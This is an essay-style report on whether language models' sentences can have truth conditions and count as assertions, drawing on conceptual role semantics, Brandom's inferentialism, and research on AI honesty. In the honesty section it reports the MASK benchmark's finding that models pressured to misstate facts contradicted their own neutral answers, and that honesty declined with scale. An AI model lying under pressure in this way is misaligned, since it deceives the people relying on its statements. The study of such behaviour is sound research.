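# Whether inferential role learned from text can ground truthful assertion in language models

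## The question and its terms

The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false, but it has clear inferential connections to other sentences. Anyone who accepts it should also accept that Australia has a capital, that the capital is on the coast and that it is in New South Wales. They should reject the claim that the capital is Canberra, since Australia has only one capital. The sentence also follows from others, such as "Australia's capital is the city with the Harbour Bridge". Some of these inferences depend on further facts about Sydney, but a speaker could make all of them correctly and still be wrong about where the capital is.

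A sentence's *inferential role* consists of what it follows from, what follows from it and what it is incompatible with. A word's inferential role is its contribution to these relations. A family of views in the philosophy of language, which owes its present form to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, holds that expressions get their meaning from such roles. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are an unusual test of that idea. A model that has processed enough text may learn that "the capital is Sydney" supports "the capital is on the coast" and is incompatible with "the capital is Canberra", without any contact with either city. Is that enough to make its sentences true or false? If so, does the model *assert* them, as a person does when they put a sentence forward as true and have to answer for it?

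Inferential role alone does not make "Sydney is the capital of Australia" false. The sentence conflicts with "Canberra is the capital of Australia", but that makes it false only if the Canberra sentence is true. The Canberra sentence has an equally orderly role, since it implies that the capital is inland and rules out Sydney. Together, the two roles show only that at most one of the sentences is true. A fact about Australia determines which one is true, and that fact bears on the Sydney sentence only if "Sydney" is about Sydney. Philosophers call the relation between a word and what it is about *reference*, and the way the world must be for a sentence to be true its *truth condition*. The dispute is over whether inferential role can also provide reference and truth conditions.

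### Three questions

Arguments about whether language models mean anything by their words tend to conflate three questions: whether the words have any content, whether that content includes a truth condition, and whether producing the words amounts to asserting them.

It is an open question whether a language model's outputs mean anything. An ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence has not used that sentence, and neither has a parrot that has learned to mimic it. Grindrod (2024) starts from these two cases and asks whether language models are like the ant and the parrot. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain kinds of intentions, which a language model cannot plausibly have. If they are right, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" on a chatbot's screen is neither true nor false,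 because it has no literal meaning.

Even if a language model's words have content, it doesn't follow that its sentences have truth conditions. "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" has content but is neither true nor false. Declarative sentences are a harder case, because we expect them to be true or false. Imagine a reader who learns from a manual that every dap is a morl, that no morl is a fesh, and several thousand more things like this, with no hint of what any of them are. The reader could soon draw conclusions and catch contradictions, and some philosophers would grant the words content on that basis. Yet there may be no answer to how the world would have to be for "There are more daps than feshes" to be true. On one view, language models are in this situation with every word they have.

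A sentence can have a truth condition without being asserted. If a novelist has a character say "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the line is false, but the novelist has not claimed it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, relies on the same distinction. Its honesty norms cover "sincere" assertions, in which the speaker puts a claim forward as true in the first person. They do not cover "performative" assertions, which both sides know are not a direct expression of the speaker's views, such as a persuasive essay or role-play that a user requests. Anthropic assumes that Claude's other statements are sincere assertions. Whether any model output meets the norms that govern assertion is a separate question from whether it is true.

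### What a model learns from

In 1953 the educational psychologist Wilson L. Taylor introduced a test in which students guess the words missing from a passage. Language models train on much the same task, as Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out, usually with the gap at the end of the text so far. Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, more or less random at the start. Given a run of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure looks up which token did come next and shifts the values slightly, so that this token would have received more probability. Over a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the quantity that training tries to make small is

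L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the total surprise of the model at each token given the ones before it.

Suppose a half-trained model, given the words "The capital of Australia is", assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3. If the text continues with "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.6, about 0.5. If the writer made the common mistake and put "Sydney", the loss is −ln 0.3, about 1.2, and training makes the model more likely to predict "Sydney". The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the word in the text, not on which city is the capital. If one writer in ten makes this mistake, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which writers do, the best possible predictor gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.1.

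Søgaard notes that most models have room to memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they have to learn regularities that let them guess. A large part of the argument is about what those regularities amount to.

A *base model* has had only this training. It continues text, so if given a question, it may well continue with another question. Developers turn it into a chatbot by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on dialogues, often with a reward for answers that people prefer or that a checker marks correct. The difference matters because some philosophers think that a chatbot's words can refer but a base model's cannot.

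"Text-only" describes data in which every training example is a string of characters, with no pictures, sounds or sensor readings. Such data can still be connected with the world, since people who had been to Canberra wrote some of those strings, and a railway timetable is text too. Fine-tuning can also be text-only if people are rating text.

Most of the leading models no longer learn from text alone. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a web page that collects and grades these summaries, counts 80 of them. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists web documents, code, images, audio and video for the first stage of training, and instruction, reinforcement learning and human preference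 data for the later stage. On the form for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked text, image, video and audio under public datasets. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) reports text and images in the data it crawled from the web. Some models are still trained only on text. Maynard, who compared several of the summaries on a personal blog, found that the entries from open labs were text-only.

The text-only model is now partly an idealisation, but a useful one. If text alone can give a model's words truth conditions, pictures are helpful but unnecessary. Otherwise, we need to explain what pictures add, which is not obvious for many words, such as "capital". Being a capital is a legal and political status, and a model could process every photograph of Sydney Harbour without learning from them that Australia's federal parliament is in another city.

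### Truthful and honest

*Truthful AI* (2021), an early and influential proposal for AI truthfulness standards, distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. An *honest* system avoids asserting anything it does not believe, though its beliefs may be false. A *truthful* system mostly avoids stating falsehoods, especially those it could feasibly have recognised as likely to be false.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the distinction exact. Let Y be some feature of the world that a question asks about, such as which city is Australia's capital. The answer y is truthful if and only if Y = y. It is honest if and only if y is the agent's own best guess, that is, if for every alternative ŷ

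Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o),

where Pr_A stands for the agent's own probabilities and o for what it has observed. An agent that puts 0.6 on Sydney and 0.4 on Canberra is honest and untruthful when it answers "Sydney", and truthful and dishonest when it answers "Canberra". Their own example is a football referee who relays an offside call from linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, on one of the occasions when they are wrong. The gap can close. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments a capable enough agent, with enough information to identify the right answer, is honest exactly when it is truthful.

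In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. They gave models a reason to misstate a fact, then asked about the same fact several times without any pressure. They counted a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicted the neutral answers, and an inaccuracy when the neutral answers contradicted the facts. Across 27 models from early 2025 and before, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). They complain that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty.

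Other sources also use these terms differently. The 2025 survey *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* defines honesty as the capacity to state both what one believes and what is accurate, which combines the two notions. Anthropic's constitution uses "truthful" to mean sincerely asserting only what one believes, which this report calls honesty.

Both notions depend on the assumption that statements and beliefs are about something, and language models put that assumption in doubt. An untruthful statement is false, so it must have a truth condition. A statement is dishonest if the speaker believes otherwise, and on the usual philosophical account a belief is an attitude to the truth of a proposition. If nothing inside a model is about Sydney, the model has no belief about Sydney that its statement could contradict.

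The research mostly makes this assumption without arguing for it, which is reasonable given its aims. *Truthful AI* adopts a minimal view of truth, on which a statement "S" is true if and only if S. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is true if and only if Sydney is the capital of Australia. This is uncontroversial, but it doesn't help decide whether the sentence means the same thing when a model produces it. Friedl and colleagues assume that questions refer unambiguously in a language the agent shares with its developers. They list this as a limitation and ask what an honest answer could be about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model of the world. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, calls honesty "operationally undefined" wherever researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a system assesses as true.

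Ren and colleagues come closest to a working answer. They treat a model as believing a claim when it gives that answer under no pressure and its answers to related questions are consistent with it. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France should also direct a traveller to Paris if they ask the way to the French capital. These links between answers are part of the belief's inferential role. The benchmark identifies a belief partly by that role and then compares it with the facts, which requires the belief to have a truth condition as well.

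Truthfulness depends less than honesty on what happens inside the model. Someone who reads "Canberra is the capital of Australia" from a chatbot learns something true however the model produced it, because the reader's English supplies the truth condition, as it would for a printed almanac. Even a person who thinks the outputs are meaningless in themselves can want them to be true when read as English. The standard in *Truthful AI* suits such a person fairly well, since it disregards why a system made a statement and defines an AI "lie" by how strongly some process selected a falsehood for the speaker's benefit, without mentioning belief. Honesty, however, requires beliefs, which a reader cannot supply for the model unless having beliefs is just a matter of being usefully interpretable as having them, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett held.

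### A map of positions

Søgaard sorts existing views by which kinds of semantics they allow a language model to have. He distinguishes *inferential semantics*, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from *referential semantics*, which concerns relations between text and the world, and he divides the second by the supposed source of reference. The scheme permits at least a dozen consistent combinations, of which he finds that people have argued for five, and he adds a sixth of his own.

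| Position | Inferential semantics | Reference through internal structure | Reference through links to speakers and writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No semantics | no | no | no |
| 2. Inferential only | yes | no | no |
| 3. Reference through structure | yes | yes | no |
| 4. Reference through communicative chains | yes | no | yes |
| 5. Reference for chatbots only | yes | no | chatbots only |
| 6. Søgaard's combined view | yes | yes | yes |

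Søgaard puts the philosopher John Searle in the first row, along with Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith and the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Hattiangadi and Schoubye belong there too, but for a different reason, which concerns intentions. The second row holds William Rapaport, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, and Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy. On the first view, a model's "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a pattern of marks. On the second, the sentence rules out Canberra as the capital, but it doesn't refer to either city, so it is hard to see what would make it false.

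On the views in the third row and below, the Sydney sentence can be false. Ellie Pavlick, Holger Lyre and Søgaard in his earlier work hold the third view, that the connection with Sydney comes from a match between how a model arranges its concepts and how things are in the world. On the fourth view, the connection comes from the people who wrote the training text, and a model picks up a name from them much as one speaker picks it up from another. Søgaard lists Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever here, along with Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, and Steffen Koch. Patrick Butlin, and Dimitri Coelho Mollo with Raphaël Millière, hold the fifth view, that a model gains reference through human feedback. On that view, a chatbot's Sydney sentence could be false even though the same string from its base model was not.

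Søgaard devised this classification, and some of the people in it might object. He says that Lederman and Mahowald are arguably agnostic about understanding, that Cappelen and Dever do not discuss language models explicitly, and that the first two camps may disagree mainly over what to call syntax. A "yes" under internal structure is also qualified, because he thinks the evidence supports *weak* reference, a link from a model's words to some other representation of the world, such as a set of images. He distinguishes this from *strong* reference to the world itself. He also notes that "having semantics" can mean producing words that have content, having internal states that have content, or understanding words. Someone who holds the fourth position could easily grant the first of these without granting the last. None of the columns concerns assertion, so a model with a "yes" in every column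 might still, like the novelist, have claimed nothing about Sydney.

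## Meaning as role in thought

The idea that a language model could have inferential semantics and nothing else comes from *conceptual role semantics*, a theory about people. According to the theory, a word or mental state gets its meaning from its role in a thinker's reasoning and, on some versions, in perception and action. Its defenders have never agreed on whether that role also determines what the word refers to, and much of what the theory implies about a machine trained on text depends on the answer.

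The philosopher Ned Block gave one of the theory's fullest defences in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986). He asks what "cat" has that "glurg" lacks, given that both are arbitrary marks. The answer he favours is that "cat" has a role in people's thinking. This would explain how meaning can affect behaviour, which is puzzling if meanings are abstract objects that a brain grasps. It would also explain why words for the same thing can differ in meaning. Suppose Block has forgotten who he is and believes he is Napoleon. If he thinks "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", he may stay where he is, but if he thinks "I am in danger of being run over", he jumps. Both thoughts are about the same man and the same danger, but they have different roles in his thinking.

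Hartry Field (1977) gave the theory a precise form, which Block describes. Let P(A | C) be a thinker's confidence in sentence A on the supposition that C. Sentences A and B have the same conceptual role for that thinker if and only if

P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every sentence C.

If a sentence's role is defined by conditional probabilities, "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital" differ in role because supposing that the capital is on the coast raises confidence in the second and lowers it in the first. Block doesn't adopt this definition, partly because it leaves out how people think of new hypotheses. It is also far from how anyone reasons, since Harman calculates that a thinker with thirty pieces of evidence would have to keep track of a billion conditional probabilities.

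Language models also compute conditional probabilities, but theirs measure how likely the words of A are to come next after C, whereas Field's measure how likely A is to be true given C. Writers seldom repeat themselves word for word, so a model may well give "Canberra is the capital" a low probability right after "Canberra is the capital", even though anyone's confidence in a sentence, supposing it is true, is 1. If a model's sentences have roles in Field's sense, we would have to look for them in how the model reasons and answers questions.

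### "And" and "cat"

Logical words suit the theory best. Gilbert Harman's "(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics" (1987), reprinted in part in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, defines "and" by what a thinker is disposed to accept. A concept C expresses conjunction if it combines two thoughts, P and Q, into a third, C(P, Q), such that P and Q together obviously and immediately imply C(P, Q), and C(P, Q) obviously and immediately implies each of them. "Imply" is partly a psychological notion here. Someone who accepts "Canberra is inland" and "Sydney is on the coast" is strongly disposed to accept their conjunction when they consider it, unless they give up one of the two. The definition doesn't need to mention an object that "and" stands for, because there isn't one.

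Harman warns that a disposition not to accept two sentences together is at best a necessary condition for their being incompatible. People are strongly disposed not to accept both "it is raining" and "I do not believe it is raining", yet both can be true. A pattern of acceptance and rejection is therefore only a rough guide to which sentences are incompatible.

The meanings of ordinary words are harder to explain by inferential role. On the simplified account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, to have the concept of a vixen is to be prepared to infer "vixen" from "female fox" and "mammal" from "vixen". That works only if "fox" already has a meaning, and "fox" has no such neat definition. Block's example is "cat". It seems true by definition that cats are animals, living beings and grown-up kittens. But dogs are animals, living beings and grown-up puppies.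 Swapping "cat" with "dog" and "kitten" with "puppy" throughout leaves the pattern of inferences unchanged. Adding that cats are feline and dogs are canine doesn't help, because "feline" and "canine" can be swapped too.

To distinguish the two words by their roles, we have to include inferences that do not hold by definition, such as the one from "cat" to "probably purrs". A model's training text has plenty of these. But people disagree about them, so it is unclear which ones a person or a model must accept to mean *cat* by "cat".

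### How far the role reaches

Block calls a role *short-armed* if it stops at the thinker's skin and *long-armed* if it extends to things in the world. He motivates the distinction with a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam about Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which people there call "water". Block imagines that he and his double on Twin Earth each find their trousers on fire beside a swimming pool. Both think "water puts out fires" and jump in. "Water" has the same short-armed role in both heads, but it refers to H₂O in Block's thought and to XYZ in his double's.

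If meaning were only short-armed role, neither man's thought would have a definite truth condition, because its truth depends on which liquid it is about. On that view, a text-only model's sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" could have a rich role and still be neither true nor false. The model also lacks part of the role that Block's double has. Block defines conceptual role as mediating between sensory inputs and behavioural outputs, so even a short-armed human role for "red" includes what happens after light reaches the eye. A text-only model takes in and produces only tokens, so its role for "red" can match only the part of ours that connects the word with other words.

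Block himself holds a *two-factor theory*. One factor is the short-armed role, which he calls *narrow meaning*, and the other connects the representation with its referent or truth condition. He thinks the role determines what kind of connection counts as reference. If Moses did none of the things the Bible says he did, and was instead an Egyptian fig merchant who made up stories about himself, most of us would say that Moses didn't do those things, rather than that there was no Moses. Block takes this to show that we use "Moses" for whoever stands at the right point in the history of the name, whether or not our descriptions fit him. We use the name this way because of its role in our thinking, but who that person was depends on history.

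A text-only model might learn the first of these facts. It might treat the fig merchant story as a supposition about Moses, and so use "Moses" as a name in the way we do. Whether its word then refers to Moses depends on whether the model has the right historical connection to him, which its inferences can't settle. The two-factor theory therefore allows a model's sentences to have truth conditions, but inferential role alone would not supply them. Block also says he is willing to settle for a theory of human meaning rather than of meaning in general, so applying it to machines goes beyond what he defends.

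Harman rejects the division into two factors. He uses a "long-armed" notion of role that covers relations to things in the world, including past and future things. A concept is the concept *red* partly because of its involvement in perceiving red objects. Anything with the whole role would then have reference too, but a text-only system seems bound to lack much of the role of "red". It may lack less of other roles, so whether role learned from text can ground truthful assertion could depend on the word. Harman thinks that inference matters more for concepts of number than for concepts of colour, and he leaves open whether perception has any part in fixing the concept expressed by "because". A model that runs commands on a computer also acts on files, so it might have a long-armed role for "file" even if it has none for "red".

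Harman's long-armed theory could also turn out more favourable to text-only systems than his examples suggest. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet they refer to elms when they say "elm". According to Block, Harman explains this by counting the word's role in experts' minds as part of its role for these speakers. Perhaps a model's role for "elm" can likewise include the word's role in the minds of the botanists who wrote some of its training text. Block objects that this makes the long-armed theory the two-factor theory under another name, because the part of the role inside the skin is his first factor and the part outside looks like an ordinary theory of reference. I find no answer to this in Harman's examples. If Block is right, the model's connection with the botanists would give it reference, rather than its skill at inference.

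Christopher Peacocke relies on role the most. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992) he identifies a concept by what a thinker must do to possess it. To possess conjunction, for example, a thinker must find certain inferences "primitively compelling", which means roughly that the thinker needs no further reason to accept them. These are the inference from P and Q to "P and Q", and the inferences from "P and Q" to P and to Q. A *determination theory* then assigns the concept whatever reference would make those inferences preserve truth. If P and Q are both true, "P and Q" must be true, or the first inference would lead from truths to a falsehood. If either is false, "P and Q" must be false, or one of the other two inferences would lead from a truth to a falsehood. This gives the whole truth table for "and". Conjunction is an easy case, since Rudolf Carnap showed in the 1940s that the usual rules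 for "or" and "not" don't fully determine their truth tables.

This is the most promising of the four versions for a text-only system, because reference follows from meeting the conditions for having the concept. But Peacocke's conditions for concepts such as *red* and *square* involve perceptual experience, which a text-only system doesn't have. And the derivation for "and" assumes that P and Q are already true or false.

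### Piantadosi and Hill on language models

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, then a researcher at DeepMind, applied conceptual role semantics to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). The paper replies to Bender and Koller, who hold that a system trained only on text cannot learn meanings because it has no access to what the words refer to.

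Their reply begins with words and phrases that have meaning but no referent. We understand "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion" even though neither thing exists. San Francisco has no king, but we can still reason that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio. These cases don't show that reference is dispensable, however. "There is an aphid-sized accordion in this room" is false because of the sizes of aphids and accordions, so its truth value depends on what its parts refer to.

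"Postage stamp" is a better example because stamps exist. Piantadosi and Hill imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house and, for intelligent ants, stamps made of pheromones. Nobody who learned the word had considered all of these, so they can't have learned it as a list of referents. They learned roughly that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, it was immediately clear that people could buy stamps with them. Piantadosi and Hill take a similar example in physics from Block's *Semantics, conceptual role* (1998). The equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining them separately, and most people who can use it know very little about what mass ultimately is.

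If meaning consists in such relations, we should look for it in how a model's internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill therefore reject arguments from the training objective. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, but we can't infer from this what internal organisation it developed to predict well. A symbol inside the model means "and" if it combines with the symbols for true and false in the right way, whatever the training rewarded. For the same reason, good prediction doesn't prove that a model has the right organisation. Piantadosi and Hill accept this, and call the question of whether it does empirical. They think models' success at tasks that depend on relations between concepts suggests that the answer is partly yes.

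They also explain why text might be enough to learn the relations. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner may be able to work back from the writing to the concepts, as astronomers worked back from the moon's motion to gravity. They compare this to a result from the study of dynamical systems. Packard and colleagues (1980) showed that measurements of a single changing quantity can sometimes reveal the geometry of a system with many dimensions. The comparison also suggests a limit, because the method recovers the shape of the system's behaviour, up to a smooth distortion, but doesn't identify the physical quantities involved. Someone given only the measurements could reconstruct the shape without knowing whether they came from a dripping tap or a chemical reaction.

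Piantadosi and Hill say that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, but they do not argue that a model's sentences have truth conditions. They treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, relevant to some concepts and not to others. It is plainly relevant to "Sydney". They also say that the right relations between concepts allow you to determine reference. This is plausible for "postage stamp", which applies to whatever people buy and attach to letters for delivery, but only if "letter" and "buy" already refer. If every word can refer only once the others do, the model is no better off than the reader who learned from a manual that every dap is a morl. One could accept their whole argument and still deny that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false when a model produces it.

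### Holism

People disagree about the inferences that distinguish "cat" from "dog." Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore generalize this objection, arguing that if some inferences contribute to a word's meaning, it is hard to find a principled reason to leave out the rest. *Holism*, the view that all of them contribute, has strange consequences. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia draws different inferences from "the capital of Australia" than someone who thinks it is Canberra. On a holistic theory, they mean different things by the phrase, so they aren't disagreeing. For the same reason, a chatbot's mistake about the capital couldn't contradict what its user knows.

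Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* (1991), add an argument from *compositionality*, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. This principle explains how we understand sentences we have never met before. Suppose you believe that brown cows are dangerous. The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" is then part of the role "brown cow" has for you, but it doesn't seem to come from the roles of "brown" and "cow", since you may think that most brown things and most cows are harmless. So inferential roles, unlike meanings, are not compositional. A defender of the inferential role view could reply that only inferences true by definition count toward meaning, but that requires a principled line between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and many philosophers since W. V. Quine have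 doubted that there is one.

Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, replies that compositionality adds nothing to the original problem. If all inferences count, the role of "snake" already includes the inference to "dangerous if rattling", so the role of "rattling snake" follows from the roles of its parts. He makes this exact by defining the value of a sentence as a pair of sets, the inferences to it and the inferences from it. The value of a word is the set of all such pairs for sentences that contain the word. You could then find the value of "Water floats ships" by searching the value of "water" for that sentence's pair.

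This technically satisfies the principle, but it does less to explain how anyone understands a new sentence, because it already includes the sentence's role in the word's value. Block concedes that a separate psychological theory has to explain how people represent and combine word meanings. Language models need such an explanation too, since they have a finite number of parameters and have to handle sentences that were not in their training text.

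To address the remaining problem, holism, Block suggested in 1986 replacing sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity along many dimensions. Even if the whole of a word's role determines its meaning, not every difference in role has to make a difference in meaning. All of a student's marks may determine their final grade, but two students with different marks can get the same grade. A defender would still have to state the rule that takes roles to meanings, and nobody has worked one out for a word like "cat".

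Two-factor theorists have a more direct explanation of how people who draw different inferences can still disagree. Two people can disagree about Australia's capital because both are referring to Australia. A chatbot and its user could disagree in the same way if the chatbot also refers to Australia. This is a good answer to Fodor and Lepore, but it relies on reference, which a text-only model may lack.

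### The AND-gate

Hattiangadi and Schoubye challenge conceptual role semantics on logical words, where the theory looks safest. They grant, for the sake of argument, that it is right about these words and that a model's inputs and outputs obey the rules for "and", but they still deny that the model's "and" means anything. An AND-gate is an electronic component whose output is on when both of its inputs are on, and off otherwise. It has the same structure as conjunction, but its two states could be bright and dim, or high and low voltage, and nothing about the structure makes them *true* and *false*. In their view, "and" expresses conjunction only if the expressions on either side of it express propositions.

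The gate's behaviour doesn't even determine which logical word it would express. Engineers usually read high voltage as "true", and on that reading the gate computes "and". If we read low voltage as "true" instead, the output is true whenever at least one input is, so the same gate computes "or".

Defenders of conceptual role semantics can reply that they define "and" by its role among thoughts that someone accepts, not by a bare table of ones and zeros. Harman's definition works this way, and so does the one David Chalmers gives in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, where a mental symbol AND picks out conjunction if accepting P and accepting Q jointly lead to accepting P AND Q, and accepting P AND Q leads to accepting each of them. An AND-gate accepts nothing, and its inputs have no further roles, whereas "Canberra is inland" is connected with thousands of other sentences about cities,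 coasts and governments.

The reply handles the AND-gate case, but the defender must then show two things about the model. The first is that it has a state of accepting a sentence, rather than just continuing a text in which someone else accepts it. The consistent answers that Ren and colleagues use to identify a model's beliefs are a candidate for this state. The second is that the sentences it accepts have content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny this, but they rely on their separate argument about intentions. A role theorist who thinks that sentences get their content from their roles will not accept that premise, so the AND-gate adds little to the case against the theory as a whole.

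Logical words can contribute little to the theory's defence. The rules for "and", for example, determine the truth value of "Canberra is inland and Sydney is on the coast" once each half has a truth value, but they cannot give "Canberra is inland" its truth value.

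## Meaning as a place in the practice of giving reasons

*Inferentialism*, which the American philosopher Robert Brandom developed from Sellars's work, explains meaning by what speakers can hold one another to, whereas conceptual role semantics explains it by what happens in a thinker. Anyone who says "Canberra is inland" can be held to "Canberra is not on the coast", even if they never think of the second sentence. Norms therefore determine a sentence's role, and people's habits of inference are only evidence of it. Brandom also denies that truth and reference are relations that explain meaning, so he would reject the demand for something beyond this role to give "Canberra is inland" its truth value.

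### Three kinds of move

In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Sellars compared using a language to playing a game and distinguished three kinds of move. Some go from the world into language, as when a person sees rain and says "It's raining". Others stay within language, as when someone infers "The streets will be wet" from "It's raining". The rest go from language to action, as when someone says "I'll take an umbrella" and takes one.

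Moves into language, such as saying "it's raining" in response to rain, aren't inferences, because rain is not a premise, but they depend on inferences for their meaning. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things may be as reliable as a person, but it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*, quotes Sellars's view that words describe objects, rather than only label them, because they place those objects in "a space of implications".

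A text-only model can make moves within language, but its other moves are much more limited because everything it receives is already text. A user who types "It's raining here" has made the move from the world into language, and the model continues from there. The model can then write "Take an umbrella", but somebody else has to act on that advice. Words about text are an exception. A model can respond to a French message with "Your message is in French", and it can write "I will answer in French" and then do so. It therefore has a more complete role for "French" than for "rain".

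Whether the gap matters depends on how much of the game of giving reasons is needed for meaning. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, explain that Brandom distinguishes *strong inferentialism*, which includes in a word's role the perceptual circumstances in which people apply it, from *hyper-inferentialism*, which leaves them out. They concede that a text-only model may fit hyper-inferentialism but not strong inferentialism, which is the version Brandom holds. Hyper-inferentialism might work for "and", but it is hard to believe for "red", since relations between words aren't enough to distinguish red from another colour with the same pattern of relations.

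People also lack some of these moves. Someone blind from birth can talk sensibly about red things while relying on other people to see them. At a 2025 conference in Zurich, *Exploring Reasons, Rationality, and Rationalism*, Ryan Simonelli argued that a model can master inference, and so have concepts, from training on language alone. He based this on a "global" version of strong inferentialism, and concluded that language models are *sapient*, meaning that they use concepts, without being *sentient*, or aware. The comparison with a blind speaker only partly supports him, because that speaker can still feel rain, while a text-only model relies on other people for nearly everything outside the text.

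### Material inference

Some inferences are good because of their logical form. "If it's raining, the streets are wet; it's raining; so the streets are wet" stays good if we consistently replace "it's raining" and "the streets are wet" with any other sentences. A *material inference* is good because of what its words mean. Brandom's example in *Articulating the Structure of Reasons* is the inference from "Berkeley is to the west of Pittsburgh" to "Pittsburgh is to the east of Berkeley". If we replace "east" with "north", the inference becomes bad, although its logical form hasn't changed.

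Sellars and Brandom think people must be able to treat the speaker's inference as good before they can understand the conditional "if one place is west of another, the second is east of the first." They therefore disagree with a logician who might say that the speaker has left out this conditional as a premise. In their view, people use "if ... then" to put into words what they were already doing. Brandom calls this view *logical expressivism*.

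Adding information can turn a good material inference into a bad one. "Tweety is a bird" is a good reason to conclude "Tweety flies", but not once we add "Tweety is a penguin". Material inferences also can't always be chained. "Tweety is a penguin" implies "Tweety is a bird", which normally implies "Tweety flies", but we shouldn't conclude that the penguin flies. Arai and Tsugawa give the example of inferring "I can buy a paperback priced at twenty dollars" from "I have twenty dollars", which people accept without checking that there is a bookshop nearby.

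Arai and Tsugawa argue that language models also make material inferences, because nobody programmed them with rules of logic and they learned instead from text in which people had made such inferences. This is a plausible account of how models learn, but a common inference may still be a bad one. Many people have probably reasoned that since Sydney is Australia's largest city, it must be the capital. A model that learns what people tend to infer learns this too, so an inferentialist needs to explain what makes an inference correct rather than merely common.

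### Commitment and scorekeeping

Brandom's explanation begins with what people do when they make claims. In *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), he says that a speaker who makes a claim undertakes a *commitment*, and so becomes responsible for it. The speaker may or may not have *entitlement* to the commitment, roughly a right to it. Entitlement can come from observation, from reasons, or from the word of someone else who was entitled. Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. People do hold incompatible commitments, but they aren't entitled to them.

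Suppose Ann tells Ben that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Ben can keep track of Ann's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*. He counts her as committed to the capital being on the coast, even if she hasn't thought about it, and notes that she can't also be entitled to say that the capital is Canberra. If Ben accepts her word, he can repeat the claim to others and refer them back to Ann for reasons. If he challenges it, she has to defend it or withdraw it. Horty (2026), in a review of *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*, centres his summary of Brandom's view on this exchange of challenge and defence. He also notes that Brandom applies inferentialism mainly to empirical language, whereas much other work on it starts from proofs and leads to a view of mathematics.

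Ben also has to work from two points of view. Suppose Ann says, "The capital of Australia has a famous harbour bridge." Her remark makes sense as one about Sydney, which she believes is the capital. Ben believes the capital is Canberra, so he takes her to be committed to a harbour bridge there, and he can report that she said *of Canberra* that it has one. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom uses such reports to explain what it is for a claim to be about something. When Ben says what Ann's claim is about, he uses his own view of the facts to work out what follows from her words. The explanation relies on two people, each with their own commitments, rather than starting from a link between a word and a city.

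### "True" and "refers"

If Ann says that Canberra is inland and Ben replies "That's true", Ben commits himself to the claim that Canberra is inland without repeating Ann's sentence. "That's true" gets its content from her sentence, much as "it" gets its reference from "a map" in "Ann bought a map and gave it to Ben". Brandom treats "refers" similarly. Ben can use the phrase "the city Ann referred to as the capital" to take up Ann's words and talk about the same city without agreeing that it is the capital.

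These words would still be useful if people could always repeat each other's sentences. "Everything in the atlas is true" commits a speaker to thousands of claims, including ones the speaker hasn't read. "Ann thinks that everything in the atlas is true" attributes the same commitment to Ann. But on Brandom's account, neither word names a relation between language and the world that could explain why sentences mean what they do. He says that in using semantic vocabulary we are "not representing or describing how the world is". In *Elenchus* (2026), the computer scientist Bradley Allen describes the resulting order of explanation, in which inferential role comes first and truth and reference are devices for making inferential relations explicit.

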